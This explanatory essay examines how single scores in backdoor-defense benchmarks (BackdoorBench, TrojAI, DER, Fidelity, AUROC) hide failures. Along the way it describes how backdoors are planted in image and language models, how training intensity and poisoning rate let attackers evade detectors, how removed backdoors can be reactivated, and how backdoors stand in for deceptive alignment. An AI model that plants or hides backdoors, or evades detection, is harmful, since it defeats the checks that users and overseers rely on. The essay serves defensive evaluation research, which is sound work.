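# How aggregate scores hide failure modes in backdoor and anomaly defense benchmarks

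## What do these benchmarks test, and what does a score summarise?

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour planted in an AI model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase in a prompt, or any other condition the attacker chooses. On ordinary inputs the model works normally, so its owner can test it at length and see nothing wrong. Researchers have proposed many defenses. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) analysed 183 papers on them, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Researchers compare defenses on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of attacks, models and data. They usually sum up each defense in one number, which anyone choosing a defense will look at first. That number is an average, often an average of averages.

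### Backdoors in pictures and in text

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack for image classifiers. The attack targets a user who pays someone else to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and checks its accuracy on private test images before accepting it. The paper's backdoored traffic-sign classifier would pass that check, since its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%, but it classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored model for American signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

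A simpler backdoor makes the model assign every picture containing a trigger to one class. The attacker adds a checkerboard patch to a small share of the training images, changes their labels to "airplane" and lets training run as usual. The model learns to recognise airplanes, but also to associate the patch with the "airplane" label. It still classifies an ordinary photograph of a frog correctly, but labels the same photograph "airplane" once the patch is added. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a checkerboard trigger of this kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* to illustrate how the same answer can have two different causes inside a model.

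Language models can be backdoored in the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text that included a few hundred poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and produced gibberish after it. The attack worked with 250 documents at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although these documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. It failed with 100 documents. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

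### Three tasks

Benchmarks test defenders on three tasks. One is to decide whether a model is backdoored. The defender has the model, and perhaps some clean data, but has never seen the trigger. Some methods look for statistical oddities in the model's weights, and others try to reverse-engineer a pattern that would act as a trigger. Both kinds of method produce one verdict or score per model.

Another task is to flag triggered inputs. The defender runs the model and scores each input as it arrives. (Some defenses apply the same idea to the training data, before there is a model.) In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, compared this task with judging a model "at rest". ARC expected flagging to be "radically easier", because the defender has the triggered input and only needs to recognise it. Some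 theoretical results support this. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes how researchers used digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the weights can reveal. If the model is smooth enough, a defender who sees the triggered input may still catch it by averaging the model's output over slightly altered copies of that input. But ARC also proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient defender will catch even at run time.

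The remaining task is to remove the backdoor. The defender alters the model, for instance by training it further on clean data or by pruning suspicious neurons. This succeeds only if the trigger stops working and the model otherwise behaves as before.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a more ambitious version of flagging inputs. It means flagging outputs that a model produced by unusual internal processing, even if they look normal. ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The diamond may appear on camera because it is still there, or because a thief has tampered with the cameras, and the predicted picture is the same in both cases. A detector would have to detect that the model predicted the picture for a new reason in the second case. Part of the motive is concern about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well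 in training so that it can act differently later.

Keenan and colleagues point out that nobody can readily produce a deceptively aligned model to test detectors on, so researchers use backdoored models instead. For example, a backdoored classifier may have two mechanisms for answering "airplane", one that responds to wings and one that responds to a checkerboard trigger. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can check whether the detector is right about each one. ARC concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because an adversary plants a backdoor, whereas deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training and its trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning. A good score on planted backdoors is evidence about anomalies in general only as far as the analogy holds. Some researchers have therefore tried other kinds of models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky"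 Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tests detectors on models that follow different rules for answering in different contexts.

### The measures, on twenty pictures

Suppose we test the airplane classifier, without any defense, on twenty pictures, none of them of an airplane. Ten are clean and ten carry the patch. The model labels every clean picture correctly and labels every patched one an airplane. Its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it gets right, is 100%. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants, is also 100%. The same measures work for text once someone defines success. In their German experiment, Souly and colleagues defined ASR as the share of triggered outputs in which the model switched language, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs in which it did not.

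Now add a detector that gives every picture a suspicion score from 0 to 100:

- Patched pictures: 97, 94, 91, 88, 85, 80, 76, 71, 62, 35
- Clean pictures: 90, 68, 55, 48, 41, 33, 27, 20, 14, 8

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the detector flags a case. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags. Both rates rise as the threshold is lowered.

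| Threshold | Patched pictures flagged (TPR) | Clean pictures flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 70 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 60 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 30 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The operating point is the threshold at which someone runs the detector, together with the resulting TPR and FPR. Plotting TPR against FPR for all possible thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC. The AUROC is 1 for a detector that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses.

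The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen attacked case scores above a randomly chosen clean one, which makes it easy to work out by hand. Ten patched and ten clean pictures form 100 pairs. The three highest-scoring patched pictures outscore all ten clean ones, giving 30 pairs. The next five outscore nine each, adding 45. The patched picture that scores 62 outscores eight, and the one that scores 35 outscores five. The total is 88 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88.

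A detector also changes the ASR and the clean accuracy, by amounts that depend on how rejected pictures are counted. Keenan and colleagues count a rejected patched picture as a failed attack and a rejected clean picture as an error. Under that rule, a threshold of 70 lowers the ASR in the example from 100% to 20% and the clean accuracy from 100% to 90%.

### BackdoorBench and TrojAI

BackdoorBench is a public collection of code, models and results for image classifiers. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran 8 attacks against 9 defenses in the first *BackdoorBench* paper (2022), because researchers had been testing new methods against few rivals and in settings that did not match. Their enlarged version, also called *BackdoorBench* (2024), has code for 20 attacks and 32 defenses. For the published evaluation, they tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses on four image datasets and four model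 designs, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the training images. That produced 11,492 attack-defense pairs. The measures include clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. Robust accuracy matters because the model may still misclassify an image when the attack fails (the patched frog may be classified as a ship). Wu and colleagues also compute the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which combines the fall in ASR and the loss of clean accuracy into one figure. Their leaderboard lists every pair, so readers can look up any single result.

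IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) is the programme's final report. The test team trained 19,264 models, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models of up to 9 billion parameters, and about half of them contained trojans. In one set of language models, the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test models hidden and ran competing teams' software on them without network access, and the results appeared on a public leaderboard. Teams could still use repeated submissions to improve their results, so the testers kept a further set of models in reserve to check for overfitting.

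In most TrojAI rounds, each case is a whole model, so an attacked case is a backdoored model and the TPR is the share of backdoored models that a detector flags. The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams began to clip their probabilities and spent much of their time on calibration, and the programme moved to AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. For the removal rounds, it used Fidelity, the share of attack success removed multiplied by the share of accuracy kept. The rounds differ greatly in size. A March 2021 round on sentiment classification had 504 test models, while an April 2024 round on language models had 12. Twelve models yield at most 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so the AUROC in that round rests on far fewer comparisons than the toy example above.

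### Four kinds of averaging

ASR and clean accuracy are already averages over inputs. Suppose a defense reduces the ASR of the airplane backdoor to 11% on a dataset with ten equally common classes. It may be missing one in nine patched pictures at random, or it may be stopping the patch on eight of the nine other classes and missing it on every truck. The ASR is the same, but in the second case an attacker who discovers the gap can use trucks and succeed every time.

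Researchers then average over attacks. A benchmark tests every defense on a fixed list of attacks, called an attack suite, and the usual mean gives each attack equal weight. Attackers may not use these attacks equally often, and they need only one that works.

AUROC averages a detector's performance over thresholds, including those nobody would use. In the example, a defender who can tolerate no false alarms catches three out of ten patched pictures, even though the AUROC is 0.88.

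Composcores such as DER and Fidelity average over separate goals, stopping attacks and keeping the model accurate. They fix how much each goal counts, and a user may weigh the goals differently.

A single headline figure can combine all of these summaries. Keenan and colleagues report an average DER of 0.93 for their detector on BackdoorBench, against 0.83 for the next best defense. Each DER is calculated from averages over inputs and combines the two goals, and the headline figure is the mean over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They chose the threshold that gave the highest DER rather than averaging over thresholds, which a defender could not do without knowing which inputs were attacks. They disclose this, report the seven results for one dataset separately, and suggest that a practitioner might instead set the threshold for a chosen FPR, such as 5%, on trusted data. For language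 models they report AUROC.

Single scores are still useful. Abad and colleagues found that researchers evaluate their defenses in such different ways that fair comparison is nearly impossible, and reporting the same metric on the same benchmark is an obvious remedy. A single score also helps because nobody can choose a defense by reading 11,492 results one at a time. But an average can mislead someone who has to rely on a defense, because they will run it at one threshold, on their own inputs, with their own view of how much a false alarm matters, and perhaps against an attacker who has studied it.

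## What is lost when stopping attacks and keeping accuracy become one number?

Most ways of removing a backdoor also cost the model some accuracy, so anyone who ranks defenses by a single number has to decide how much accuracy a stopped attack is worth. The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) trades them one for one:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Each fall is the undefended model's figure minus the defended model's, so a drop of 20 percentage points counts as 0.2. The "max" counts any rise as zero. A defense scores 1 if it cuts the ASR from 100% to 0% without reducing accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so a DER of 0.6 is only 0.1 above having no defense.

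### One point for one point

Suppose a defense cuts the ASR from 100% to 0% but lowers clean accuracy by 20 points. Its DER is (1 − 0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.90. Another defense leaves clean accuracy unchanged but cuts the ASR only from 100% to 20%. Its DER is (0.8 − 0 + 1) / 2, which is also 0.90. The scores are equal, though few users would be indifferent between a model that is less accurate in everyday use and one that still lets an attacker succeed in one of every five attempts.

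Near-ties of this kind occur in published results. Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested nine defenses against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Against the low-frequency (LF) attack, fine-pruning, which removes suspect neurons and then retrains the model on clean data, left an ASR of 21% and an accuracy of 92%. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which trains a new model and makes it unlearn suspicious examples, brought the ASR below 1%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 72%. The DERs were 0.8839 for fine-pruning and 0.8844 for ABL.

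DER also measures changes in percentage points rather than as shares of their starting values, so the range of possible scores differs from one test to the next. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one of the attacks succeeded only 28% of the time before any defense. A perfect defense against it would score 0.64, while a defense that stopped half of a fully successful attack would score 0.75 if it kept accuracy intact. The undefended models classified only about 56% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly, so no defense could lose more than about 56 points of accuracy. As a result, a "defense" that made the model give the same answer to every picture would average about 0.67 over the eight attacks in that test, provided the answer was not the attacker's. That is higher than the 0.63 average of I-BAU, a real defense in the same comparison.

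### What DER measures in a detector

Zhu and colleagues designed DER for methods that alter the model. Keenan and colleagues also applied it to detectors, which leave the model alone and reject inputs. Since they count rejected inputs as failed attacks or as errors, the ASR falls by the undefended ASR times the TPR, provided that the detector catches successful attacks as often as unsuccessful ones. Clean accuracy falls by the undefended accuracy times the FPR, if false alarms are equally common on inputs that the model gets right and wrong. So:

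DER = [1 + (undefended ASR × TPR) − (undefended accuracy × FPR)] / 2

When the undefended ASR and accuracy are both close to 1, this score is roughly (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. That formula is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks that the detector catches and the share of clean inputs that it lets through.

A detector with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 10% therefore scores 0.93, as does one with a TPR of 87% and an FPR of 1%. Either kind of detector could produce Keenan and colleagues' headline average, which is also 0.93. On a service that receives 100,000 ordinary requests a day, the first detector would reject 10,000 of them and the second 1,000. In the example with twenty pictures, the thresholds of 70 and 60 both score 0.85, although lowering the threshold to 60 catches only one more patched picture and doubles the false alarms.

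Whether the extra catches are worth the extra false alarms depends on the base rate and on what each kind of error costs. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, the average cost per input is:

p × (1 − TPR) × cost of a missed attack + (1 − p) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Balanced accuracy gives TPR and FPR equal weight. This matches the expected harm only if p, the share of inputs that are attacks, times the harm of a missed attack equals (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If the two errors are equally harmful, half of all inputs would have to be attacks. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a missed attack would have to be 999 times as harmful as a false alarm. Ranking detectors by DER applies the same weighting to recognizing stop signs as to sorting a photo album, though it may be right only for the stop signs.

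The approximation fails when the model is inaccurate, because rejecting a picture that the model would have misclassified does not lower the score. With an ASR near 100% and an accuracy of 56%, a detector that rejects every input scores about 0.72. Since Keenan and colleagues used the threshold with the highest DER, no detector in their comparison could score much lower than that on Tiny ImageNet, whereas removal methods had no such minimum. The lowest average for a detector on that dataset was 0.78, compared with 0.51 for the weakest removal method, and the scoring rule may explain part of the gap.

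### Who uses DER, and under what names

Zhu and colleagues proposed DER in April 2023, in a paper that also introduced FT-SAM, the defense with the best average DER in its tests. Wu and colleagues adopted DER for BackdoorBench and added a related score, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy. Later papers used DER for more than photographs. *PBP* (2024) applied it to malware classifiers, and *TimeGuard* (2026) adapted it to time-series forecasting by substituting relative changes in forecasting error. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) lists it as one of three primary metrics, beside accuracy and ASR. DER is still far from universal, and it is not among the main metrics that Abad and colleagues list from their 183 papers.

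Abad and colleagues also complain that researchers name their metrics inconsistently, and DER is a good example. Wu and colleagues call it a "rate" rather than a "rating", and *TimeGuard* uses "Defense Effective Rate". Keenan and colleagues use the original name in their text but "Detection Error Rate" in the caption of their main results table, even though a higher score is better. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses "Defense Efficacy Rate" and prints the formula with its two terms swapped and a bracket misplaced. If falls count as positive, the printed formula gives a perfect defense a score of −1. The paper reports results as high as 98%, so they evidently come from the usual formula.

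*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) uses the name "Defense Efficacy Rate" (DER) for a different quantity, the share of all test requests that a chatbot's guardrail handles correctly. This is plain accuracy, and it depends on how many of the test requests are attacks. If 90% of the requests are harmless, a guardrail that blocks nothing scores 0.90, but it would score 0.50 under BackdoorBench's DER.

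### Accuracy gains that count as zero

Zhu and colleagues explained that they put the "max" in the formula because a defense rarely raises accuracy or ASR. On BackdoorBench, however, some defenses do raise accuracy, for a reason unrelated to backdoors. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) traced the gains to the training settings for three of the benchmark's attacks. Training usually makes smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end, which add the last few points of accuracy. For these three attacks, the settings schedule the first reduction for the moment when training stops, so the resulting models are undertrained. A defense that includes further training supplies what was missing.

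To show this, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of each backdoored model with the same settings but almost no poisoned images (ten at most), and ran the same defenses on it. For WaNet, one of the three attacks, three fine-tuning defenses raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers corrected the training schedule, the same defenses lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.78 points. When they gave the flawed schedule to BadNets, whose settings had been sound, a loss of 0.50 points became a gain of 2.08.

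The "max" in DER records all such gains in accuracy as zero. Using the accuracies on the public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues calculated that this happened in 13 of 15 results for the undertrained models and in none of 25 for properly trained ones. A reader who saw only the DER would conclude that the defense does not reduce accuracy, although it would have reduced the accuracy of a properly trained model.

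*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin et al., 2024) reports an average accuracy of 91.70% for models treated with its defense, against 91.34% for undefended models. When Xu and colleagues ran this defense on WaNet's twin, which had no backdoor to remove, the twin's accuracy also rose, by 1.11 points. With the corrected schedule, the defense lowered the twin's accuracy by 2.59 points. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers proposing defenses and found two, including Lin and colleagues' paper, whose claim of no accuracy loss rests on the undertrained models.

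Rankings are much less affected, since all defenses against a given attack start from the same model. Correcting WaNet's schedule changed the order of only 3 of the 28 pairs of defenses, and those pairs were already too close to separate.

The twins also matter to anyone who plans to apply a defense to every downloaded model, because most of those models will presumably be clean. Benchmarks such as BackdoorBench measure accuracy loss only on backdoored models. A defense called SAU lowered accuracy by 1.39 points on models backdoored with BadNets but by 2.70 points on their clean twins. If one download in ten carries such a backdoor, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1.39 + 0.9 × 2.70, or about 2.57 points, nearly twice the loss used to calculate SAU's DER.

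### Fidelity, and a leaderboard where doing nothing beats three entries

The TrojAI programme's composite multiplies where DER subtracts:

Fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × [accuracy after / accuracy before]

For language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. Because both terms are proportions, a weak attack no longer lowers the best possible score. Because they are multiplied, a defense that fails completely at either goal scores zero. The model that gives every picture the same answer has a DER of about 0.67 but would have a Fidelity of about 0.01. The two composites can also rank defenses differently. Against the LF attack, ABL had a very slightly higher DER than fine-pruning, but its Fidelity works out lower, at 0.76 against 0.78.

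Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI sets the first term to 1 for clean models, which have no attack to remove, so only the accuracy term affects their score. Someone who does nothing therefore earns 1 on each clean model and 0 on each backdoored one, and their average score equals the share of models in the test that are clean.

The final report reproduces the leaderboard for a round on language models in late 2024:

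| Place | ASR after treatment | MMLU score, all models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 77.3% | 58.9% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 75.5% | 55.4% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |
| 7 | 58.3% | 23.4% | 0.22 |

The leaderboard also gives separate MMLU averages for backdoored and clean models. Comparing these with the overall average implies that about four in seven of the models were backdoored, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. Three of the seven entries scored less than that. The winner scored only 0.09 more, and the triggers still worked about two times in three. The runner-up stopped more attacks but lost more of the models' general ability, and finished 0.01 behind. Someone who saw only "0.52" might suppose that the winning method solved half the problem, but Reese and colleagues call complete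 removal an unsolved problem in their summary.

### The case for a composite

The same leaderboard shows why the programme wanted a composite score. If entries had been ranked by ASR alone, the sixth would have won and the seventh would have come second. Both had MMLU scores of about 25%, which is what guessing earns on four-option questions, so these teams had stopped attacks largely by wrecking the models. A ranking by MMLU alone would have put the third entry first, despite its ASR of 76%.

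Either goal is easy to meet if the other does not count. Leaving the model alone preserves its accuracy, and a model that no longer works cannot do what an attacker wants. The method in *DUP* (2025) cleans language models by balancing a training objective that removes the backdoor against one that preserves ordinary performance. When the second objective was switched off, the ASR fell to 0 and the model became unusable. On ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Abad and colleagues found that all but one of the defenses they tested either left the ASR high or reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

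A composite also obliges researchers to measure both things, which many fail to do. According to Abad and colleagues, about 65% of defenses at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences come with an ASR. Only about 48% and 39% come with a clean accuracy. (Some of the rest are detectors, for which TPR and FPR may be more natural.)

### Would the two numbers do as well?

Reporting ASR and clean accuracy side by side gives the same protection as a composite score, because a wrecked model has low clean accuracy and an untouched backdoor keeps ASR high. Readers who also have the undefended model's figures can calculate DER, Fidelity or any other combination, but they can't recover ASR and clean accuracy from the composite alone. Wu and colleagues already plot clean accuracy against ASR, with one mark for each combination of attack and defense, so readers can see which defenses let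 attacks through and which damage accuracy.

Reporting ASR and accuracy separately does not give a complete ranking. A defense with both a lower ASR and a higher accuracy than another is better on any sensible view. But on the LF attack, neither fine-pruning nor ABL is better on both measures, and a leaderboard has to put one above the other. Instead of using a composite, it can set a limit on the loss of accuracy and rank the defenses within that limit by ASR. With a limit of two points, ABL drops out of the LF comparison, as does I-BAU, which lost four. FT-SAM then ranks first with an ASR of 4%, and fine-pruning second with 21%.

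The limit is also a value judgement, and FT-SAM, which lost 1.94 points, only just meets it. But users can see the limit and change it. Reese and colleagues similarly let the end user of their metric decide how much robustness and how much accuracy is acceptable. A composite is still useful for sorting a long table if the two scores it combines appear beside it, as they do in Zhu and colleagues' results.

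### What a low attack success rate leaves open

Reporting ASR and accuracy separately does not help if the ASR is misleading. After a removal method has run, a low ASR shows that the original trigger, as the tester applied it, seldom produces what the tester counts as success. With language models, that definition of success can be narrow. If the tester counts only one exact sentence, a model that responds to the trigger with a close paraphrase will appear to be free of the backdoor.

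The backdoor may also be dormant rather than gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers that several leading defenses of the time had brought to a low ASR. The backdoor quickly returned when they briefly trained these models on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger. Clean models did not learn the backdoor from the same training, so the treated models must have retained some of it. The researchers also devised an attack that reactivates the backdoor by slightly altering each input, without changing the treated model's weights.

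Backdoors can be removed more thoroughly than this. Min and colleagues retrained models on real triggered pictures with correct labels, and these models kept a low ASR after the same test. Defenders do not normally have such pictures, but a new method that used reconstructed triggers instead also withstood the test much better than existing methods. Two defenses with the same ASR and clean accuracy can therefore differ in how easily an attacker could restore the backdoor. The problem has persisted since 2024. In their 2026 report, Reese and colleagues warn that vulnerabilities may remain after treatment and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

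## What does an average over attacks conceal?

Two hypothetical defenses are each tested against ten attacks that always succeed on an undefended model. The first stops nine of the attacks completely and has no effect on the tenth. The second cuts the ASR of every attack to 10%. Neither reduces clean accuracy. The first defense has a DER of 1 on nine attacks and 0.5 on the tenth, for an average of 0.95. The second has a DER of 0.95 on every attack, so its average is the same. An attacker who can choose the attack will succeed every time against the first defense and one time in ten against the second.

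Real defenses can be uneven too. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) compared their own defense with four others on six attacks and considered the worst result as well as the average. None of the other four resisted every attack, while theirs kept the ASR below 2% in its worst case.

### Twenty-five results behind one average

Keenan and colleagues report an average score of 0.93 for their detector and 0.83 for the next best defense. Each average combines 25 scores, which the paper's appendix lists.

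The runner-up is STRIP, a detector that blends each incoming picture with a hundred clean ones and flags it if the model's prediction hardly changes. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.975 against TrojanNN, an attack whose trigger is a pattern built to activate particular neurons. Against WaNet, which warps the whole picture too slightly for people to notice, it scored 0.500 even at its best threshold, no better than using no detector. The blending presumably destroys the warp.

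Other defenses were more erratic. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, scored 0.500 against five of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.959 against another. ABL ranged from 0.124 to 0.916 on the same dataset. A score below 0.5 means the defense reduced accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success rate. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, ABL scored 0.020 against WaNet, which is possible only if accuracy fell by at least 96 percentage points.

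The table below gives the mean, the fifth-lowest and the lowest of each method's 25 scores. The first three rows are variants of Keenan and colleagues' detector, which makes many small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether its errors on a new input rise and fall together with its errors on trusted inputs. The variants combine these comparisons in different ways. The other rows are existing defenses.

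| Method | Mean | Fifth-lowest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCC | 0.928 | 0.879 | 0.765 |
| CLC | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.500 |
| Mean | 0.890 | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| STRIP | 0.833 | 0.599 | 0.500 |
| ANP | 0.800 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| DDE | 0.784 | 0.537 | 0.495 |
| I-BAU | 0.782 | 0.518 | 0.494 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.773 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| TeCo | 0.758 | 0.558 | 0.500 |
| ABL | 0.669 | 0.293 | 0.020 |

Every existing defense did no better than having no defense at least once. The lowest scores therefore strengthen the case for CCCC, whose lead over STRIP grows from 0.095 on the mean to 0.265 on the lowest score. They also separate CCCC from CLC, whose average is nearly as good. CLC and the Mean variant both scored 0.500 against the Bpp attack on Tiny ImageNet. That result is odd, because a detector that rejected every picture should have scored roughly 0.7 on that dataset. The search for the best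 threshold may have missed this option, a possible error that the averages hide.

CCCC has the higher average, but STRIP did better in 10 of the 25 combinations. About 60% of CCCC's lead comes from the four WaNet results, and without them the lead would shrink from 0.095 to 0.044.

A ranking by worst attack can mislead too, if it covers only one dataset. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score of ANP, which prunes neurons, was 0.902, against 0.864 for CCCC. Someone who cared only about the worst attack on that dataset would choose ANP. But ANP averaged 0.593 on Tiny ImageNet, where it scored about 0.5 against four of the six attacks. (Small differences between attacks need some care in any case, because the undertrained models that Xu and colleagues identified include those for Bpp as well as WaNet.)

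All these scores are for models in which the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training pictures. When the attacker poisoned only 0.1%, the average for Keenan and colleagues' best detector of single inputs fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest existing defense. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so neither helped much. Part of the fall may come from the way DER is calculated, because a backdoor planted with so few pictures may work only some of the time, and a weak attack lowers the highest possible score. Either way, the headline figure of 0.93 applies only to the 5% poisoning rate, and attackers can choose a different rate.

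### Easy and hard trojans in the same test

An average can also combine groups of attacks that nobody knew were different. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on 40 language models that the TrojAI testers had trained for the April 2024 round, some with several trojans each. The testers built a linear probe for each trojan. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, then averaged the states separately for prompts that set off the trojan and prompts that did not. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for scoring new prompts. A defender could not copy this directly, because it requires examples of the trigger. When the testers used the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

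The trojans fell into two groups. In the first, the training data placed the attacker's chosen text directly after the trigger, and the probes averaged 0.998. In the second, the text appeared at a random later point, and the probes averaged 0.865. The overall mean describes neither group well, and it depends on how many trojans are in each. If nine in ten had been in the easier first group, the same probes would have averaged about 0.985.

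The grouping also changed the apparent reason some trojans were harder to find. Across all the trojans, ASR and AUROC had a correlation of 0.82, which suggested that stronger trojans were easier to detect. But the correlation was only 0.48 among the easy trojans and −0.20 among the hard ones. Reese and colleagues concluded that the placement of the attacker's text mattered more than the strength of the trojan.

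The average leaves out some attacks. The April 2024 round admitted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers had an ASR above 95%. But a weaker trojan may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since a trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. The testers therefore ran each team's best detector on 12 models whose triggers had all fallen short of 95%. Four of these detectors had the same perfect AUROC of 1.0 in the official round, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst of the four did about as well as guessing.

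Twelve models is a small sample, and an August 2023 round on question answering gave a different result. The testers ran every team's submissions on models with much weaker trojans, and the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05. Weak trojans are evidently harder to detect in some settings but not in others, so a benchmark has to include them to measure whether detection gets worse.

### How hard the attacker trains the backdoor

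An attacker can also evade detectors just by changing how intensively they train a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors that decide whether a text classifier is backdoored. On 140 models from an earlier TrojAI round, the detectors caught 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored ones. The researchers then planted their own backdoors and varied only the training intensity. In "conservative" training, they poisoned less data, adjusted the model less at each step, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. In "aggressive" training, they made larger adjustments and went through the data 200 times.

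Each approach made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, a detector that had caught every backdoored model caught none. Aggressive training worked better against two of the three detectors, and conservative training worked better against the third, PICCOLO. PICCOLO had been the best of the three on the TrojAI models, but in one of the two datasets it caught almost none of the backdoors, even when the models were trained in the ordinary way.

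Yan and colleagues examined one of the backdoors to see why the detectors failed. Two of the three detectors, including PICCOLO, search for a trigger by gradually changing a candidate in whatever direction brings the model closer to the attacker's answer. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger had an effect, so the search had no gradual improvement to follow. After conservative training, the search could reach the trigger, but its effect was too weak to stand out. The third detector compares statistics of the model's weights with those of example models, and aggressive training pushed the weights outside the range of those examples.

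These experiments used one small language model and tasks with two possible answers, so the size of the drops may not carry over to larger systems. But the TrojAI testers reached a similar conclusion from many more models. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors worked well despite changes in model design and source data, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

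### Three thousand experiments

The broadest evidence comes from Abad and colleagues, who surveyed the literature and then ran over 3,000 experiments on image classifiers. They varied the attack, model design, dataset and poisoning rate, and each of these could change how a defense was judged.

NAD, a method that retrains the model, was the best defense overall on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On conventional image networks, it left an average ASR of about 25%. It reduced the ASR to 1% or less against triggers that add a simple pattern to the picture, but it failed to stop Narcissus, an attack whose poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. NAD is thus more like the first of the two invented defenses than the second.

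The model design also mattered. A defense called Trap and Replace cut the average ASR on CIFAR-100 to about 7% for one conventional network, but only to about 51% for a vision transformer, a newer design. The dataset mattered even more. Only Metasift, which filters the training data, worked on ImageNet-1K, where it left models with an accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, it left them with an average accuracy below 13%.

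The ranking of two defenses reversed when the poisoning rate changed. On CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the training images poisoned, Metasift left an average ASR of 8% and another defense, PDB, left 34%. With 20% poisoned, Metasift left 68% and PDB left 21%.

A defense that handles subtle attacks may still fail against crude ones, so testing only the difficult cases can miss failures. On CIFAR-100, a method called compatibility clustering left an ASR of 93.8% against BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the study. Abad and colleagues recommend testing on easy attacks as well as hard ones.

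They also tried to measure consistency directly, by calculating how much each defense's ASR varied from one dataset to another. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB did best. On ImageNet-1K, however, the first two had reduced accuracy to almost zero, and PDB had failed altogether. Several other runs timed out or crashed. If a benchmark leaves out failed runs, failing to finish the hardest tests can improve a defense's average.

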